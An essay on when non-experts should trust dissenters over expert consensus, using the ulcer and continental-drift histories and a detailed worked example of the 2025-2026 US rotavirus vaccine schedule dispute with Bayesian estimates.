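When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that planets had nearly collided with the Earth. The theory seemed obviously right to Alexander. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and a third to waves from a meteor strike. Each was convincing, but they couldn't all be true. Alexander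 concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

If a non-expert finds false arguments in a subject as convincing as true ones, being convinced by an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his beliefs. Alexander goes a little too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right. Ignoring an argument leaves the probability he gives its conclusion unchanged, and that probability should never have been zero.

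Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not in fields that he knows little about and that are famous for deceptive arguments. Readers can find their own exceptions the way he did, by looking up the best case for a contradictory theory before accepting one that most experts reject. If both cases convince them, they can't judge arguments in that field by how convincing they sound.

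He adds that people who never learn this caution are more likely to become terrorists or follow writers like Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong. The people behind two of the best-known successful dissents had more than a convincing argument.

### Marshall and Warren on ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. They blamed ulcers on excess acid and prescribed drugs to reduce it. The drugs worked while patients took them, but the ulcers usually came back.

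Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the hospital, joined Warren in 1981. They examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach. The Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's first paper on the subject, though the official responsible later implied that this was a mistake.

Specialists had good reason for doubt at this stage, because the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and his stomach became inflamed. This showed that they could harm a healthy stomach, though he didn't develop an ulcer. Much better evidence came in 1988, when he, Warren and colleagues published a trial of treatments for duodenal ulcers. Within a year of healing, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21%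 of those who didn't.

In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, about eleven years after Marshall and Warren first published. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Yudkowsky's questions fit the case quite well, since drug companies earned billions from acid reducers, which patients took for years, and the companies had much less to gain from a short course of antibiotics. Despite those incentives, specialists in several countries tested the idea within a few years.

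### Wegener on continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since drifted apart. Geologists took decades to accept the idea. Wegener pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that their rocks match. Both continents also have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that couldn't have swum across an ocean. He also cited traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

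Most geologists, especially in Britain and America, rejected the theory. They explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and objected that nothing could push a continent through solid rock. Wegener suggested tides and the Earth's rotation, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also thought that Greenland was moving more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres at most.

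Wegener died in Greenland in 1930. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers measured the magnetism of old rocks and found matching magnetic stripes on either side of undersea ridges, where new sea floor forms and spreads outwards. By the late 1960s most geologists accepted that the continents move, more than fifty years after he had said so.

Geologists were right that Wegener's mechanism for continental drift failed, but they were too sure that no other would be found. A well-read outsider in 1930 could reasonably have thought that drift had a fair chance of being true, but had little reason to be confident of it, because the evidence that settled the question didn't exist yet.

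### The dissenters nobody remembers

People who reject an expert view often cite Wegener or Marshall, but a list of successful dissenters can't show how often dissenters succeed. Suppose 1,000 qualified people challenge their fields and 20 are right. If 15 of those 20 become famous, along with 15 of the 980 who are wrong, then half of the famous dissenters are right, although only 2% of all dissenters are. Rejection by experts isn't evidence for a theory, because experts also reject nearly all the wrong theories.

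Like Marshall, Peter Duesberg challenged the expert view. A distinguished molecular biologist at Berkeley, he argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and that AIDS had other causes, such as drug use. In 1988 a novice could have seen that both men had relevant training and that many specialists disagreed with both. But Marshall had a trial in which patients stayed free of ulcers if they stayed free of the bacteria, and Duesberg had no such result. From 1996, combinations of drugs that attack HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS, which shouldn't have happened if HIV was harmless. President Mbeki of South Africa nevertheless put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delay in providing HIV drugs caused more than 330,000 deaths.

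Marshall, Warren and Wegener all had specialist training or had done years of research, whereas a novice usually has to decide whether to side with someone like them.

### Conditions for departing, and warning signs

Imagine a woman in 1989 whose ulcer keeps coming back and who has read about Marshall's trial. Her doctor still believes that acid is the cause. She could reasonably take the dissenters' side, because several things were true together:

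- **She could name an obstacle.** The makers of acid reducers had little reason to promote a cure, and this didn't bias her or Marshall in the same way.
- **Qualified people agreed with her.** Specialists who had examined the evidence were already taking the bacteria seriously.
- **The dissenters had risked being wrong.** The ulcers could have come back just as often without the bacteria.
- **She could trace the main claim.** The trial was in a leading medical journal, and its central result was a comparison of two percentages.
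- **She knew the best reply.** Critics had said that the bacteria merely lived in damaged tissue, and the trial gave evidence against this.
- **A mistake would cost her little.** She could ask her doctor for a short course of antibiotics and go back to the acid reducer if it failed.

If only one or two of these are true, she has reason to ask her doctor more questions, but not to think he is wrong.

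Other signs suggest that a person should stay with the experts:

- She discovers corruption or bad incentives in every field that disagrees with her, and never in one that agrees.
- Her explanation of why experts reject the theory would fit equally well if the theory were false.
- She can't state the experts' reasons in words that they would accept.
- The dissenters have shown their evidence to people who could judge it, and hardly anyone has moved towards them over many years.
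- When the dissenters' predictions fail, they change the theory and remain just as confident.
- Acting on the theory means giving up something that works, as it did for patients who stopped taking HIV drugs.

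## A worked case: American childhood vaccine advice in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026 American parents had two conflicting lists of childhood vaccines. The CDC had stopped recommending several vaccines for every child, but the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, still recommended them. A mother with no medical training couldn't check the research behind either list. If her son was six weeks old, she had to decide soon, because the rotavirus vaccine, one of those in dispute, has to be started before a baby is 15 weeks old.

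### How the two lists came apart

For about 60 years the CDC relied on a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Its members reviewed the evidence on each vaccine and voted, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt their advice. Under federal law, the results determine which vaccines insurers must pay for.

In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the federal judge Brian Murphy describes how this arrangement broke down. On 27 May 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary who had urged people to stop trusting experts, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He didn't consult the committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he began appointing new ones. In June the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative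 thimerosal, and in September it made COVID-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers had tested negative.

The AAP published its own schedule on 19 August 2025. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" the same day, and warned doctors that they might lose legal protection if they departed from the CDC's list.

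On 5 December 2025, President Trump told the health department to compare the American schedule with those of other rich countries. On 5 January 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, approved a new schedule without involving the committee. It kept every vaccine available but moved several from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making". Doctors give routine vaccines by default, whereas shared decision-making has no default and the doctor and parent decide together.

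The AAP kept the old recommendations in an updated schedule later that month. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii had already formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, and those four and a number of other states followed the AAP. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for information, and that some began writing their own.

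### Seventeen diseases or eighteen

Accounts differ on whether the January 2026 schedule cut the routine list from 17 diseases to 11 or from 18. The comparison in the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) explains most of the difference. The routine list covered 18 diseases in January 2025, and 17 after COVID-19 came off that May. The January 2026 schedule then removed hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease, RSV, rotavirus and flu. The 11 that stayed are measles, mumps, rubella, polio, whooping cough, tetanus, diphtheria, Hib, pneumococcal disease, HPV and chickenpox.

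So 18 is correct for the start of 2025, and 17 for just before the January change. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) gives 17 for 2024, when COVID-19 was still on the list. That count probably leaves out RSV, because babies receive ready-made antibodies against it instead of a vaccine.

### What the court decided

The AAP and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the new committee's votes and the appointments of 13 of its members. He gave two main reasons. Congress had written the committee into several laws, so the CDC's director couldn't change the schedule without it. Kennedy had also skipped the usual screening of new members, though the law requires such committees to be balanced.

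In this preliminary ruling, Murphy found only that the medical groups were likely to win their case. He was also ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully, and by the same reasoning he would have blocked an excellent schedule if officials had issued it the same way. A parent therefore can't cite the ruling as proof that the rotavirus vaccine is good for babies.

The government's main defence was also about power. Murphy asked its lawyer whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches where people could catch measles, and the lawyer said no. Even if the lawyer were right, it would give the CDC only practical authority, which is no reason to believe its advice.

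Some of the ruling does help a parent judge the people involved. The government didn't dispute that O'Neill had left the committee out of most of the changes. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that Murphy also reviewed the new members one by one and called some "distinctly unqualified". A judge is a novice about vaccines, but he can tell from a CV whether someone has ever worked on them.

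### What has happened since the ruling

The ruling put rotavirus back on the CDC's routine list, but the administration has kept trying to change both the committee and the schedule:

- **29 April 2026:** The government appealed. It contested only the block on the 13 appointments and left the rulings on the schedule and the votes alone.
- **19 May:** The CDC announced a revised charter for the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) says that it broadens the expertise members may have and puts more emphasis on vaccine safety.
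- **29 May:** Trump signed an executive order that called the review behind the January schedule a "guiding resource". It told the CDC and the committee to update the schedule as far as the law allows.
- **June:** The government asked the appeals court to hurry. Its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) recalls its argument that Murphy should have blocked only enough appointments to restore the committee's balance.
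- **July and August:** The health department rewrote the charter of a second body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, to include alternatives to vaccination such as dietary supplements. All of its members' terms had expired, so Kennedy can choose every new one.
- **10 August:** Trump signed another order, which called for doctors to give childhood shots at separate visits.
- **6 October:** The appeals court heard the case. Its chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy hadn't explained why blocking the appointees was justified.

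The vaccine committee had cancelled two meetings by then. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) said on 10 November that the department was accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. The officials who removed the rotavirus vaccine haven't said they were wrong. At the end of 2026, the CDC's official schedule matches the AAP's on rotavirus only because a judge restored the old list.

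### The administration's reasons

Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, and Martin Kulldorff, a statistician at the health department, wrote the review behind the January schedule. They compared the United States with 20 other rich countries. All 20 recommended vaccines against the same ten diseases but differed on the rest. Denmark, the review's main comparison, leaves out several vaccines that American babies routinely receive. Danish officials have excellent health records, and their health service pays to treat any illness that a vaccine could have prevented. It is reasonable to ask why Americans vaccinate every baby against rotavirus when these officials see no need to.

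Kennedy justified replacing the committee by saying its members had conflicts of interest. His best example is from 1998, when the committee backed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine. Congressional investigators later found that four of the eight members who voted for it had financial ties to companies developing rival rotavirus vaccines. RotaShield turned out to cause a bowel obstruction in roughly one baby in 10,000, and its maker withdrew it in 1999.

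The review also pointed to falling trust in health care and falling vaccination rates. A parent who thinks that officials recommend every vaccine with equal force may refuse the measles vaccine along with the flu vaccine. A shorter list might persuade more people to accept the most important vaccines. Høeg and Kulldorff added that companies have little incentive to look for side effects, and that researchers had studied the schedule as a whole too little since the Institute of Medicine asked for such work in 2013.

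### The replies

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress without taking sides on policy, found that the review didn't explain how it chose its "peer" countries and contained almost nothing about how American health care differs from theirs. The review also offered no evidence that moving vaccines to shared decision-making makes parents more trusting or more likely to vaccinate.

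The conflicts of interest Kennedy described were mostly a problem of the past. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of committee members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Even a 5% rate is worth reducing, but Kennedy could have done that by dismissing only the members with ties instead of the whole committee. In the RotaShield case, American monitoring detected the obstructions within a year of the vaccine's launch, and the committee then withdrew its recommendation.

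The complaint about safety research is partly fair, since the Institute of Medicine described real gaps. But its committee thought a trial that left some children unvaccinated would "needlessly endanger" them. The complaint is weakest for rotavirus. Because of RotaShield, the makers of the two current vaccines each ran a placebo-controlled trial with more than 60,000 babies.

### Separating the facts about rotavirus from the policy

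Rotavirus causes vomiting and diarrhoea that can dangerously dehydrate a small child. The mother's question contains three questions of fact:

1. How likely is an unvaccinated baby to end up in hospital with rotavirus?
2. How much does the vaccine reduce that risk?
3. How often does the vaccine cause serious harm?

Experts can answer all three, because hospitals count admissions and researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. She can answer for her own son whether avoiding a treatable illness is worth a small risk, since that is a question of value. Whether the government should make vaccination the default for everyone is a policy judgment.

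Most of the disagreement is about policy. The Danish Health Authority found that rotavirus put more than a thousand Danish children in hospital each year but killed only about one every five years. Denmark's programme aims to prevent death and lasting harm, so the authority left the vaccine out. Finland, Norway and Sweden had about as much rotavirus disease, but they also wanted to prevent hospital stays, and they recommend the vaccine for every baby. The four countries could agree on every fact and still reach these decisions, so Denmark's decision is very weak evidence that the vaccine doesn't work.

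### Comparing the people, procedures and evidence

Three groups have advised American parents about this vaccine:

| | Advisory committee, 2006 | AAP, 2026 | Health department, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Outside experts on vaccines | Specialists in children's infections | Senior federal officials, including a statistician with long experience of vaccine safety |
| **Procedure** | Working group, public meeting and recorded vote | Committee of specialists, not in public | One month's review, with no public meeting or committee vote |
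| **Evidence on rotavirus** | Estimates of the illness prevented and the harm caused | Mostly the same trials and hospital studies | Comparisons with other countries, but no weighing of benefits against harms |

Experts wrote the January review. Kulldorff, for example, had helped develop methods that the CDC uses to detect side effects. But their procedure was much weaker than their qualifications. Nobody outside the government had a formal chance to find mistakes in the review before it took effect, and it included no comparison of the rotavirus vaccine's benefits and harms for babies.

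The AAP lacks some features that an outsider can check, such as public meetings. But it publishes its reasons, and anyone can read the research it cites.

### Interests on both sides

The AAP accepts donations from vaccine makers, including Merck, which makes one of the two rotavirus vaccines. Its members also earn fees for giving vaccines. It is suing Kennedy, so changing its position would be awkward. It would probably have kept recommending the vaccine even if the evidence had become somewhat weaker.

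Kennedy used to lead a group that campaigns against vaccines, and he has earned fees for referring clients to a law firm that was suing Merck over its HPV vaccine. He would also find it awkward to change his mind. More importantly, the January schedule demoted nearly every vaccine that some of the 20 countries leave out. It would have demoted the rotavirus vaccine whether the vaccine was excellent or mediocre, so the demotion is almost no evidence of the vaccine's quality (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

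### Counting the separate lines of evidence

The AAP and other American medical societies agree, as do the states that follow them, but they mostly rely on the same reviews, so their agreement should count as little more than one opinion.

Other evidence is more independent. Two competing companies tested different rotavirus vaccines, and in their trials vaccinated babies were at least 85% less likely to become severely ill with the virus. Hospital records showed a benefit outside the trials too. Vaccination began in 2006, and by 2017 American studies had found a median fall of 80% in hospital stays for rotavirus.

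Foreign agencies' advice is also useful evidence, because they have their own patients and budgets. O'Neill said he had relied on discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. Of these countries, Japan and Germany vaccinate all babies against rotavirus. France stopped recommending the vaccine in 2015 after deaths from bowel obstruction, but reviewed the evidence and reversed its decision in 2022. This reversal, like an expert's change of side, is stronger evidence than steady support would have been.

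The AAP recommends COVID-19 vaccines for all children from 6 to 23 months old, but Germany and Sweden don't recommend them for healthy children of that age. Because their agencies don't simply follow the AAP, their agreement with it about another vaccine is more informative.

### Putting numbers on it

The claim to test is that, for a healthy American baby, the rotavirus vaccine prevents far more serious illness than it causes. The table starts at even odds, which is low for a vaccine that regulators have approved. The likelihood ratios are invented for illustration, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The foreign agencies share a single ratio because they have read many of the same studies.

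| Evidence | First estimate | AAP's word is worthless | Critics deserve more weight | Everything less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American medical bodies recommend it** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Most foreign agencies recommend it** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Hospital stays fell** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Denmark leaves it out** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **The health department demoted it** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
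| **Joint likelihood ratio** | 38 | 13 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| **Probability of the claim** | 97% | 93% | 88% | 43% |

A mother who thinks drug companies have bought the AAP can ignore it and still be 93% confident. Someone who takes Denmark and the health department much more seriously should be 88% confident. The probability falls below one half only in the last column, for someone who distrusts the AAP, doubts the foreign agencies and the hospital records, and also gives the critics extra weight.

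### What the mother should do

Before the vaccine, rotavirus put between 55,000 and 70,000 American children under five in hospital each year. With about 4 million births a year, that means roughly 1,500 of every 100,000 children were hospitalized by their fifth birthday. The virus is now less common because most babies are vaccinated. Suppose an unvaccinated baby's risk has fallen by 80% too, to 300 in 100,000. The real risk is probably higher, since some of the fall in hospital stays came from protecting the vaccinated babies themselves.

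If the vaccine prevents 90% of these stays, vaccinating 100,000 babies would prevent 270. It would also cause between 1 and 5 cases of *intussusception*, the bowel obstruction that RotaShield caused. Doctors can usually treat it without surgery, but it is occasionally fatal. If the mother counts each obstruction as three times as bad as a hospital stay for rotavirus, the harm equals at most 15 stays, which leaves a net benefit equivalent to preventing at least 255 stays.

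She should also consider what happens if the claim is false. If the vaccine prevented only 27 stays and caused obstructions as often as RotaShield did, there would be 10 obstructions, equal to 30 stays, for a net harm of 3 stays. A much higher rate of obstruction is hard to believe, because doctors noticed RotaShield's obstructions within a year and have been watching the current vaccines for about 20 years.

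If $q$ is the probability that the claim is true, vaccinating is worthwhile when

$$255q > 3(1-q)$$

This holds whenever $q$ is above about 1.2%. Even the mother in the last column, who thinks the claim is probably false, should have her son vaccinated. The decision depends much more on how far the possible benefit exceeds the possible harm than on how much she trusts the AAP.

She should first ask the doctor whether her son has one of the rare conditions that make the vaccine unsafe, such as a severe immune deficiency or an earlier bowel obstruction. Waiting for the lawyers to finish would amount to refusing the vaccine, because he can't start it after 15 weeks of age.

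None of this requires her to agree with the AAP on policy. She may think Denmark is right and governments should recommend only vaccines that prevent death or lasting harm. Even under the January schedule, parents were supposed to decide with their doctors, and a mother who did that carefully would have reached the same answer.

The result for rotavirus doesn't apply to every vaccine in the dispute. For COVID-19 vaccination of healthy toddlers, the foreign agencies' advice would count against the AAP's and the benefit would be smaller, so the decision would be much closer.

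### Who changed their minds about the CDC

A poll by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, shows how Americans responded to these events. In one year, trust in the CDC's recommendations changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 77% | 50% |
| **Democrats** | 92% | 34% |
| **Republicans** | 63% | 67% |

The Democrats' loss of trust could be partly a response to evidence. During that year the CDC lost its expert committee and issued a new schedule without a proper review, which is a good reason to trust its new advice less. But a fall of 58 points is hard to explain by evidence alone, because most of the CDC's advice, including on measles and polio, hadn't changed. Many Democrats may have been reacting to Kennedy and Trump. Some may also have trusted the CDC too much before, because they preferred the people who ran it to its critics.

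The Republicans' rise of 4 points is small enough to be chance. If it is real, there could be a reason for it, since someone who believed the old committee was corrupt might welcome its removal. But replacing bad advisers improves the advice only if the new ones are better, and a Republican who checked would have found a schedule written in a month and new members with little experience of vaccines.

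The pollsters asked about the CDC's recommendations in general, so it is hard to tell whether people's trust followed the evidence or party loyalty. People who were following the evidence would trust the CDC's older advice more than its January schedule, whichever party they supported. They would also regain trust if the department appointed well-qualified members under the same president. Pollsters could test the first prediction now by asking about each recommendation separately.

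### Trusting a procedure and not a name

In early 2025, "the CDC recommends" meant that a committee of specialists had examined the evidence and voted in public. In January 2026, it meant that a few officials had spent a month comparing the schedule with other countries'. Since March, it has mostly meant that a judge ordered the agency to restore its old list. The agency's name and website stayed the same throughout. A parent who trusted the CDC would have believed in January that her baby didn't need the rotavirus vaccine by default, and in March that he did, although nobody had learned anything new about the vaccine.

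The old advice deserved trust because the committee's working groups weighed each vaccine's benefits, harms, cost and how practical it was to give, and critics could follow the discussion. Other bodies can copy this process. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota, for example, publishes how it searches for evidence so that others can check its conclusions. But a recent president of the American College of Physicians called the medical societies' guidance "a Band-Aid", because the societies lack the resources to replace the committee.

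The same test applies to the AAP. If it replaced its specialists with fundraisers, parents would have no more reason to trust its name than the CDC's. If the health department uses its new nominations to appoint experienced people who publish their evidence and vote in public, parents will have good reason to believe the new committee, even if Kennedy chose every member.
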